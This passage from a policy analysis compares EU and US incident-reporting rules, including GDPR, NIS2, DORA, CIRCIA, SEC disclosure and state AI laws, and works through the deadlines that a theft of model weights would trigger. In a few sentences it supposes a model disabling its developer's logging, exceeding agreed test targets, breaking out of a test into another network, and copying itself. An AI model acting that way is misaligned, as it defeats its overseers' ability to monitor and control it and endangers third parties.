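Under Article 83(4) of the GDPR, a company that fails to notify can be fined up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 400 million euros, compared with 600 million for a provider with the same turnover that breaches Article 55 of the AI Act. Thomas Helbing points out that failing to notify and poor data security are separate infringements, and that an authority can punish both. A company that reports a breach therefore avoids a fine for failing to notify, but draws the authority's attention to any security failures it may also be fined for.

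### NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 is the EU's second directive on network and information security, adopted in December 2022. Member states were supposed to put it into national law by October 2024. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. These organisations report incidents to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority.

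The duty covers significant incidents, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarises as events that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss, or damage to other people or organisations. This threshold differs from the American AI laws, where three of the four categories apply only if someone has already been harmed. Under the European rule, a hospital that finds intruders in its systems may have to report the intrusion even if they haven't done anything yet.

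The directive's text, which Springlex (2022) reproduces, sets these stages:

- **Within 24 hours** of awareness, an early warning. Where applicable, it says whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could have effects across borders.
- **Within 72 hours** of awareness, an incident notification. This updates the warning and adds a first assessment of severity and impact, along with any technical traces of the attack that other organisations could search for.
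- **On request**, an intermediate report on how things stand.
- **Within one month** of the incident notification, a final report. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report at that point and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

The drafters of NIS2 wanted authorities to know about incidents quickly and organisations to be able to ask for help, but they didn't want reporting to take staff away from handling the incident. The *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* discusses this last concern at some length, and American banks had raised it in 2021 when they objected to a 24-hour rule. NIS2 partly addresses it by requiring very little information in the early warning on the first day.

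Under NIS2, the CSIRT must reply to the notifying organisation without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and must offer guidance if the organisation asks for it. Notifying cannot by itself increase an organisation's liability, a protection that the state AI laws lack. National contact points send ENISA anonymized summaries of incidents every three months, and ENISA reports its findings to the member states every six months, so the same reports can support both emergency response and longer-term learning.

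Since January 2025, banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and other financial firms have followed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead. They must report major incidents affecting their computer systems. Whether an incident is major depends on the clients and transactions affected, how long the disruption lasted, how far it spread, what data was lost, how critical the services were and how much it cost.

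A separate Commission regulation under DORA sets the time limits. A firm must send its initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If a bank takes 22 hours to decide that an outage is major, it has two hours left. If it decides after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from the decision. The firm must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed, and a final report within one month of the latest intermediate report.

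The four-hour limit is among the shortest in European law, but it starts only when the firm itself classifies the incident as major. The 24-hour backstop makes it harder to delay classification, though a firm that classifies late for defensible reasons can still file on time.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products instead of services. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU, from routers to phone apps, must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The SolarWinds intrusion would be a clear example of such an incident. Most of the Act's other duties apply from December 2027.

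For both severe incidents and exploited vulnerabilities, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within one month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident, and within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available for an exploited vulnerability. Reports go to a national CSIRT and to ENISA at the same time, through one platform. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can still be liable for missing the later ones.

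| Rule | What triggers a report | First report | Next report | Final report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | In phases, no fixed date | None specified | €10 million or 2 percent of turnover |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | One month after the 72-hour notification | For essential entities, national law must allow at least €10 million or 2 percent |
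| DORA | Major incident at a financial firm | 4 hours from classification, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first | One month after the latest intermediate report | For member states to set |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident in a product | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the notification of a severe incident | €15 million or 2.5 percent of turnover |

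### The proposal for 96 hours

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus, that would loosen the GDPR's breach rules. A companion bill on AI became law in July 2026, but the EU institutions have not yet agreed on this one. Companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, would draw up a binding template for the notices, as Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* notes.

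The Commission also wanted a single portal, run by ENISA, for reports under several laws. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* lists five: the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the regulation on electronic identity and trust services, and the directive on the resilience of critical entities. The AI Act is not on that list, so a frontier developer that lost both user data and model weights would have to report to the AI Office separately.

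The Commission's reasons are mostly about cost. In published answers to questions, quoted in Jaeger's *The European Commission's Digital Package* (2026), it said it wanted "to boost tech competitiveness and save money for EU businesses". It aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 percent for all companies and 35 percent for small and medium-sized ones. The portal follows the Commission's principle of "report once, share many". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the underlying complaint is that companies must now report the same incident under several laws.

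Raising the threshold for notifying the authority seems to me a more important change to Article 33 than the extra day, because it would merge two tests that are now separate. At present the authority hears of breaches that carry some risk, and can order a company to warn people if it thinks the company has underestimated the danger. Under the proposal, a company that judged the risk to be less than high would tell neither the authority nor the people affected, so nobody outside the company could dispute its judgment. The authority could still ask for the company's internal record, if the duty to keep one survives, but it would need a reason to ask. Authorities would also stop receiving large numbers of notices about minor breaches, though how much that helps depends on what they do with those notices now.

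Ponce Del Castillo argues in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (2026) that the package as a whole would make it harder for individuals, and workers in particular, to prove that anyone broke the law, because companies would have to document less. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, calls for rejecting the bill altogether. The privacy group noyb objects that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure with no assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note of 1 June, records that many member state delegations had repeatedly raised the lack of an impact assessment, especially for the GDPR changes.

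In a joint opinion dated 11 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The definition also affects breach notices, since an organisation has no personal data breach to report if the data it lost does not legally count as personal.

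The member states removed the narrower definition from their own version but added a provision on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same records may be personal data for the company that holds the key to the codes but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. So a supplier that lost only coded records might have nothing to report under the GDPR, though its customer still might have to report the loss.

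Industry groups had the opposite concern, and BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* complained that the Council was weakening the simplification. The clearest example is the portal. Several governments opposed a single EU entry point because they said it would complicate the response to incidents and could endanger information systems and national security. A database of every serious intrusion in Europe would certainly interest foreign intelligence services. Under the Council's version, each country sets up its own entry point, supported by an EU-level information point. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Denmark said it would have preferred a stronger simplification.

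The Council was expected to settle its position at the end of June, but a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council reached agreement on 21 October and kept both the 96-hour deadline and the high-risk threshold. In Parliament, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. Members then tabled many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 on privacy alone.

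Talks between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In March, EU leaders asked for agreement before the end of 2026, but by November Lewis Silkin gave their target as the end of 2027. The 72-hour limit and the lower threshold remain the law in the meantime.

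### Staging by time and staging by severity

Under NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, severity determines whether an event must be reported, but not how soon. Once an event qualifies, the reports fall due in sequence. A power company has the same 24 hours to send its first report whether it loses one control room or blacks out a country. Under the GDPR, severity determines who must be told but doesn't change the 72-hour deadline. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, the deadline itself depends on severity.

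The AI Code of Practice sets the first deadline by the kind of harm, then requires updates and a final report in sequence. Basing the first deadline on harm makes sense if some harms need a faster response than others, but the company has to know what kind of harm it is dealing with. Suppose someone uses an AI model to break into a regional grid operator and part of the network fails. The developer has two days to report if the disruption is serious and irreversible. If the disruption is repairable, five days may apply because the event was a cyberattack. Probably nobody will know which on the first afternoon. Under NIS2, the grid operator has to send its warning within 24 hours in either case.

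The comparison makes NIS2 look slightly more demanding than it is, because its early warning contains far less than a first report under the Code. The Code's first report is closer to what NIS2 requires at 72 hours, and in some respects goes beyond it. However, the Code has no equivalent of the brief early warning that NIS2 requires on the first day.

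## What do US cyber incident, breach notice and securities rules require?

The United States has no general breach law like the GDPR. Companies instead follow federal, state and sector rules with different deadlines, thresholds and recipients. The nearest US equivalent to NIS2 is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022 so that one agency, CISA, would learn of serious attacks in every critical sector. More than four years later, nobody has had to file a report under it because CISA has not published the final rule.

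### CIRCIA's deadlines and scope

A covered organisation will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. It will have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too small to need a report. The statute sets both deadlines, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). The final rule can still change much else, including who must report.

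CISA's proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceed the federal small business limit for their industry. Smaller organisations would be covered if they meet a sector test, as do hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems serving more than 3,300 people and school districts with at least 1,000 pupils. CISA counted 316,244 covered organisations. About 72,000 of them are defence contractors that already report to the Defense Department, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

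The proposal sets its reporting threshold by effect. An incident counts if it leads to any of these:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorized access that came through a cloud or other outside provider, or through a compromised supply chain.

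The last of these has no minimum severity. If an attack like SolarWinds happened again, a customer whose network was entered through a compromised software update would have to report it even if the intruders took nothing. The proposal excludes threats alone and intrusions that a system's owner requested in good faith, such as penetration tests.

After the first report, the organisation must "promptly" send a supplemental report whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that it has resolved the incident. NIS2, by contrast, sets fixed deadlines for later reports. The organisation must also keep related data and records for at least two years (Cleary Gottlieb, 2024).

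### What a company gets for reporting

CIRCIA gives companies that report incidents most of the legal protection that the rural broadband association requested in its 2021 testimony. It exempts reports from public records requests. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, and courts cannot admit the report as evidence. Federal and state regulators may not bring an enforcement action against the company using information they obtained solely through a report, but they can act on the same facts if they learn them elsewhere. The restriction does not apply to regulators that accept a filing with CISA as meeting their own reporting rules.

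The act sets no fine for late filing. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it first asks for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General can enforce in court. The protections also cover answers to the first request, but CISA may pass information it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators. CISA's proposal describes the liability protection as covering reports made in compliance with the rule, so a company that files late may lose some of that protection. This could matter more than a modest fine to a company worried about lawsuits.

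Unlike CIRCIA, the state AI laws allow fines for failing to report and don't protect a company from having its own report used against it. A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies has more reason to file under CIRCIA than under the state laws, because a CIRCIA filing brings that protection and requires little beyond the paperwork.

### Would CIRCIA cover AI developers?

CISA's proposal has no category for AI companies, but information technology is among the 16 sectors. When CISA made the proposal, the small business limit for software publishers was $47 million in average annual receipts. A large frontier developer, by definition, has more than ten times that in revenue. Such a company would struggle to argue that it falls outside the rule.

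A smaller developer, such as a research company with an expensive model and few sales, might fall below the limit and still meet one of the tests for technology companies. One test covers anyone who knowingly supplies software or services to the federal government. Another covers developers of software that runs with elevated privileges or has direct access to computing resources, which arguably includes a coding agent that executes commands on a customer's machines.

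CIRCIA would require these companies to report a theft of model weights to CISA within 72 hours, even if the theft has hurt nobody, because it is a substantial loss of confidentiality. The state AI laws do not require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody.

Loss of control is harder to fit into the proposed definition of a cyber incident, which is an occurrence that actually jeopardizes a system or its information "without lawful authority". If a model disabled the logging on its developer's own servers, the developer could say that it had given the model access and nobody had broken in. CISA might answer that permission to write code does not cover switching off the logs. The exclusion for tests raises a similar problem when a model goes beyond the targets the owner agreed to. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent, CIRCIA would not apply, since no computer system would have been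 compromised.

### Why there is still no final rule

CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for its final rule on cyber incident reporting, then its own target of May 2026. A lapse in Department of Homeland Security funding delayed public meetings planned for March and April until June, when more than 1,200 people took part over four days, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA also missed its September target. On 1 October it sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

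CISA has not released the text of the final rule, so the scope and thresholds described above are those of the proposal. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how far CISA changed the proposal in response to criticism. A narrower final rule could leave out some companies that the proposal covers. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, around the time New York's and Illinois's AI laws do.

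California's AI law, by contrast, took effect about three months after the governor signed it. The legislature wrote the threshold, recipient and contents of a report into the statute, while Congress left the equivalent questions to an agency. California was also regulating only a handful of companies, so it didn't have to define coverage for organizations as varied as school districts.

### Four business days to tell investors

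The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its disclosure rule in July 2023, and large companies began filing under it that December. The rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between regular reports. A company must file within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. If it decides on a Friday, the filing is due the following Thursday, barring holidays.

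The company itself decides whether an incident is material, and must do so "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. Item 1.05 therefore combines an open standard, like the one in California's original breach law, with a fixed deadline that runs from the decision. A company that spends three weeks working out what an intrusion will cost may comply fully if that time was reasonable. The fixed deadline would then run from the end of the three weeks.

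The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely material effects on the company, including its finances. If the company does not yet know some of this, it must say so and amend the filing within four business days of finding out. It can leave out technical details that would hamper its response or help an attacker.

A company can postpone a filing only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The danger has to come from the disclosure, so a severe attack does not by itself qualify. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the Attorney General can grant a last extension of up to 60 days. The company would need an SEC order for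 any further delay.

Foreign companies listed in the United States have a looser duty. They must report on Form 6-K what they disclose elsewhere about a material incident. This applies to Alibaba, which trains some of China's leading AI models and is listed in New York.

### The campaign to rescind Item 1.05

According to LexBlog, two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the rule when it was adopted in 2023, and Republican appointees like them have since become the majority. In May 2025 banking groups, including the American Bankers Association, petitioned the SEC to drop the rule. They argue that it adds to companies' many existing reporting duties, can force a company to disclose an attack that is still going on, and gives ransomware gangs something to exploit, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*.

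In November 2023, about a month before the disclosure rule applied to any company, the gang known as ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's attack.

The point about ongoing attacks also has merit, because the four days start when the company judges the incident material to investors, even if the intruders are still in its systems. The exemption for technical details helps only partly, because intruders can still learn from the filing that they have been noticed. But investors who buy shares while executives withhold news of a serious breach pay a price that doesn't reflect it, and a confidential report to CISA would not help them. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* includes letters from the National Association of Manufacturers and a Texas bank, and a joint letter from Consumer Reports and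 other consumer groups.

A second chance to seek changes came in January 2026, when SEC Chair Atkins invited suggestions for cutting immaterial disclosures from Regulation S-K, the SEC's main disclosure rulebook (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In reply, banking trade groups asked the SEC to rescind both Item 1.05 and Item 106, the companion rule that requires companies to describe their cyber risk management each year (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). Item 106 is part of Regulation S-K, but Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, so a reform limited to Regulation S-K would not remove it. Some commenters proposed a general materiality filter, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*, but this would make little difference to Item 1.05, which already depends on materiality.

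None of this had changed Item 1.05 by late November 2026. The disclosure proposals described in A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), dated 23 November, concern executive pay, half-yearly accounts and the categories that decide how much a company must disclose. The Commission may still take up Item 1.05. But Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported that in January lawyers still expected the agency under Atkins to look closely at corporate cybersecurity, even though he had moved it away from climate disclosure.

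### AI companies that are listed, or want to be

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been subject to Item 1.05 since it began. A filing under it would be public, whereas a report to California, New York or Illinois is confidential. A listed developer might have to publicly disclose a theft of model weights that it need not report to any of the three states.

Whether a company must disclose the theft of its model weights under US securities rules depends on its size and business. If its revenue comes mainly from one family of models, the theft would probably be material, since the thief could run or sell a copy of the product. Alphabet, with its large advertising business, could more easily call the same theft immaterial.

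Item 1.05 also covers only unauthorized events that jeopardize the company's own systems or information. If a developer's model broke out of a test and into a listed company's network, that company would have to consider whether to file under Item 1.05. The developer might have nothing to file under it because its own systems were intact, though a large enough legal claim against it would have to appear in its accounts.

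A private developer has no Item 1.05 duty until it goes public. Its prospectus must describe material risks, and buyers of the new shares can sue over a material omission, so an old incident unknown outside the company may come out then. Atkins wants to make listing easier, and the SEC has proposed at least five years of lighter disclosure for newly public companies. The relief measures listed by A&O Shearman mainly concern internal-control audits and pay, and Item 1.05 currently applies to small and newly public companies as well as large ones.

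### State and sector rules

Older rules continue alongside these. The table gives the main ones, leaving out exceptions such as delays at the request of the police.

| Rule | What triggers notice | First notice due | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California breach law, as amended from January 2026 | Breach of unencrypted personal information of listed kinds | 30 days from discovery | Affected residents; the attorney general within 15 days of that notice, if more than 500 residents are affected |
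| Other states' breach laws | Similar, with varying lists of data | 30 to 60 days in many states, no fixed number in others | Affected residents, often the attorney general too |
| HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | Breach of unsecured patient information | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days from discovery | Patients; the federal health department at the same time if 500 or more people are affected, otherwise once a year |
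| New York Department of Financial Services | Cyber incident that could materially harm operations, that puts ransomware in a material part of the systems, or that another authority must hear of | 72 hours from determination; 24 hours for an extortion payment | The department |
| Federal bank regulators | Computer incident that has materially disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a bank's business | 36 hours from determination | The bank's main federal regulator |
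| Transportation Security Administration, pipelines | Cyber incident on the operator's systems | 24 hours from identification | CISA |
| Defence contracts | Incident affecting protected defence information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours from discovery | The Defense Department |

In its survey of these rules, CISA observes that those protecting national or economic security tend to have shorter deadlines than those protecting privacy, and nearly always require a report to a federal agency. The rules with shorter deadlines also require less detail. A bank can meet its 36-hour deadline with a phone call or an email, and the rule does not specify what the report must contain. Unlike most of the deadlines, the one for pipelines has become longer. The Transportation Security Administration set it at 12 hours after the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 and raised it to 24 a year later.

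New York's 72-hour cyber rule has the closest connection to AI. The Department of Financial Services has received cyber reports from banks and insurers under that deadline since 2017, and its new office will receive frontier developers' reports under the RAISE Act. The two rules differ slightly, because the RAISE Act's deadline can also run from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

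AI companies already fall under several of these laws because they hold personal data. California requires notice when leaked chatbot logs include a name attached to medical details, but not when they contain only a draft of someone's novel. A developer that processes patient records for a hospital must report a breach to the hospital within 60 days at most, and the hospital notifies the patients.

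### The 2023 attempt to make the federal rules fit together

CIRCIA also created a council of federal agencies to address overlap among reporting rules. The Department of Homeland Security drew on the council's work in a September 2023 report to Congress, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*. The report counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, with more on the way. A listed bank chartered by New York State that suffers a ransomware attack might have to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours, the state within 72 hours, and investors within four business days of determining that the attack is material. It might also have to notify customers under the laws of each state where they live.

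The department made eight recommendations to agencies. Among other things, it advised them to adopt a common definition of a reportable incident and a common deadline of 72 hours after they reasonably believe one has occurred. It also advised them to use a shared form where they can, study a single reporting portal, accept later updates, and consider delaying public notices that would endanger critical infrastructure or an investigation. It asked Congress to remove legal obstacles, fund the sharing of reports, and exempt reports from public records requests. The department had no power to impose any of these changes. Illinois also gives AI developers 72 hours to report, as does New York in most cases, while California gives them 15 days.

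Two weeks after the report recommended a 72-hour deadline, the government proposed a rule requiring its technology contractors to report incidents within eight hours of discovery. The rule was due to become final in September 2026, according to the regulatory agenda described in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). If the final rule keeps the eight-hour limit, it will be the shortest deadline for many AI developers, because many of them sell to federal agencies.

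CIRCIA has one mechanism for reducing duplicate reports. A company that reports to another federal agency need not report again to CISA if that agency requires substantially similar information within a similar time and has signed an agreement with CISA. The SEC's rule is unlikely to qualify because its filings are public and its clock starts later. The bank rule's deadline is short enough, but the rule requires too little information. The act does not limit other agencies' powers, so CISA cannot suspend their rules, even where they overlap with its own. Defence contractors and listed companies would keep their existing duties, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* criticized the 2024 proposal for widening federal reporting without harmonizing it.

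In June 2026, about a dozen speakers from local government, health care, the car industry and elsewhere were still complaining about overlapping reports at a CISA meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said in March that he wanted incident reporting to make sense to industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). In September he said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA submitted the rule for review two days after that report, and companies will be able to check his claim once the text is public.

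## When does each clock start, and how would the clocks run for one incident?

A company usually learns about an intrusion in stages. It gets an alert that may mean nothing, then finds evidence that someone got in, then works out what they took, and later judges how much it matters. This process can take weeks. Reporting laws start their clocks at different stages, so two laws with the same 72-hour window can lead to reports many days apart.

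| Rule | Clock start | Who judges that moment | Reporting window |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering the incident | The developer, under a term the statute leaves undefined | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | The developer makes a determination; a court can assess what the facts supported | 72 hours |
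| Illinois SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | As for New York's second test | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | The developer, subject to questions from the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| GDPR | Becoming aware of the breach | The company, then the data protection authority | 72 hours |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Reasonably believing that an incident has occurred | The company's technical staff, subject to questions from CISA | 72 hours |
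| SEC Item 1.05 | Deciding that the incident is material | Executives or the board | 4 business days |

### What counts as knowing

SB 53's clock starts when a developer discovers an incident, but AGORA's copy of the act does not define "discovering." Suppose an engineer sees proof of an incident on 1 March, and the safety team reads her note on 10 March. The developer could argue that it discovered the incident on the 10th. The attorney general could answer that the company discovered it on the 1st, when its employee did. Under the federal health privacy rules, a hospital discovers a breach on the first day that anyone on its staff, other than the person who committed it, knew of it or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. SB 53 has no similar rule, which helps the developer's argument a little.

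Negotiations over New York's RAISE Act covered when the reporting clock starts. Governor Hochul had proposed California's terms, a 15-day window that applied only when an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders won a shorter window and a duty to report on a reasonable belief that an incident had happened.

Other accounts from the same weeks, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* and Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), mention only a determination. Both quote the governor's signing memo, in which she promised reports within 72 hours of a determination. The statute as amended the following spring contains both tests (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

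The memo would have let a company delay its report by putting off a determination until a committee met. The second test prevents this. If engineers had strong evidence on a Monday morning and the committee signed off on Friday morning, a determination-only rule would make the report due the next Monday. Under the enacted text it would be due on Thursday, because Monday's evidence already supported a reasonable belief. A developer might claim that the word "or" lets it choose between the two tests. That reading is weak, because companies nearly always learn the facts before they make a formal determination, and the second test would have almost no effect if they could choose the later date.

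New York and Illinois offer no guidance on how long a company may investigate before its suspicion becomes a reasonable belief. CISA gave such guidance in its 2024 proposal for CIRCIA. It accepted that a company may need some preliminary analysis first, but expected this to take hours, not days, and expected technical experts rather than senior executives to do it. New York's office could adopt the same approach by rule.

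The GDPR test is slightly more lenient. Under the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 9/2022, a company is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first tip or alert, the company may investigate for a short period before it counts as aware, provided it starts promptly. The guidelines set no maximum for that period. If a supplier that handles the company's data reports a breach to it, the company counts as aware immediately.

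For signatories of the EU Code, the clock starts once the developer knows both that an incident has occurred and that its model was involved, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If attackers use a model to disable a power grid, the developer may read about the blackout that evening but learn of its model's involvement only when investigators call three weeks later. It then has two days to report. Read literally, the rule gives an odd result when the developer learns of its model's involvement before the harm occurs. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model helped someone break into a hospital, and a patient dies because of the attack on 15 March. The ten-day limit for reporting a death would have expired on 11 March, before the patient died. The AI Office would surely count from the day the developer learned of the death,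 but the Code does not specify this. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code left unanswered.

The SEC's window starts latest, because a company must understand an incident fairly well before it can judge the incident's importance to investors. In the release accompanying its 2023 rule, the SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay in making that judgment, such as postponing a board committee meeting past the time normally needed to convene one, or loosening internal deadlines for assessing an attack. The SEC also said that a company may know enough to decide before it has all the facts, particularly when intruders have reached its most valuable information. For an AI developer, that information would normally include the weights of its best model.

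### The Irish regulator's Twitter decision

Under all of these tests, a company can argue that it did not yet know about the incident. Ireland's Data Protection Commission rejected that argument from Twitter in December 2020.

The case concerned a bug in Twitter's Android app. If a user who had restricted their tweets to approved followers changed the email address on their account, the app could make the tweets public without telling them. Twitter later identified 88,726 affected users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Its Dublin subsidiary was the controller of their data, and the American parent processed the data on the subsidiary's behalf.

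The commission's decision traces how the news moved through the group:

- **26 December 2018:** someone reports the bug through a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws.
- **29 December:** a contractor that has assessed the report passes its results to the American parent.
- **2 January 2019:** the parent's security staff review the results after the holidays and refer them to its lawyers.
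- **3 January:** the lawyers conclude that the company should treat the bug as an incident.
- **7 January:** the Dublin subsidiary's data protection officer hears of it. Staff had failed to add him to the internal ticket.
- **8 January:** the subsidiary notifies the commission.

The subsidiary said it became aware of the breach on 7 January and reported it a day later, within the 72-hour limit. The commission held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, so the limit expired on 6 January and the notice was late. It reasoned that a controller must have a working process for learning of breaches from the company that handles its data. If a failure in that process could delay the start of the clock, a badly organised company would get more time to report than a well-organised one. The commission fined the subsidiary €450,000 for the late notice and for keeping an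 inadequate record of the breach.

The decision is narrower than the phrase "should have known" might imply. Someone in the corporate group already had the facts on 3 January, and the delay came from how that information was passed on within the group. The commission did not rule on whether a company should have known of a breach when the evidence was in logs that nobody had read. It also has no authority over the AI Office or American courts. Its reasoning would apply most easily to a developer that serves Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, because the American parent would again learn of a breach first.

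### One theft, without an injury

This example uses an invented company headquartered in San Francisco. It is listed on an American exchange, has well over $500 million in revenue, trains frontier models and has signed the EU Code. Its subsidiary in Dublin is the controller for European users. All times are Pacific.

On Monday 1 March 2027 at 09:00, an alert shows unusual traffic leaving a server. On Wednesday 3 March at 09:00, investigators confirm that an intruder has copied the weights of the company's main model and the records of several thousand customers, many of them in California and the EU. On Friday 5 March, executives decide that the event is material. Nobody has been harmed.

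**GDPR.** The subsidiary is aware by Wednesday at 09:00, so its notice is due 72 hours later, on Saturday 6 March at 09:00 (17:00 in Dublin). Weekend hours count. A 1971 EU regulation on counting time excludes the hour in which the starting event falls, which would technically extend the deadline to 10:00, but it would be unwise to rely on that. If the authority decided that Monday's alert already gave reasonable certainty, the notice would have been due on Thursday at 09:00. The two days of checking seem defensible if the alert was ambiguous. Because the company has a Dublin base, it can notify the Irish commission alone. Under Guidelines 9/2022, a company with no establishment in the EU would have to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live.

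**EU Code.** The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Its glossary defines the exfiltration of weights to include access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor", which covers theft by an outsider as well as a model copying itself. Counting from Wednesday, the report is due on Monday 8 March. The company could dispute whether a theft alone is reportable, but as a signatory it would probably report.

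**CIRCIA.** If the final rule is in force by then and keeps the proposed thresholds, the report is due 72 hours after the company reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred. Counting from Wednesday's confirmation, the deadline is Saturday at 09:00 at the latest. But CISA expects companies to form that belief within hours and may consider two days of analysis too long, so Thursday would be the safe date.

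**SEC.** Friday's decision starts four business days, which run from Monday to Thursday 11 March.

Under California's breach law, the company must notify affected residents within 30 days of discovery if the records include the listed kinds of personal information. Counting from Wednesday, the deadline is Friday 2 April. The company would also notify the attorney general about the customer records, but that notice need not mention the weights.

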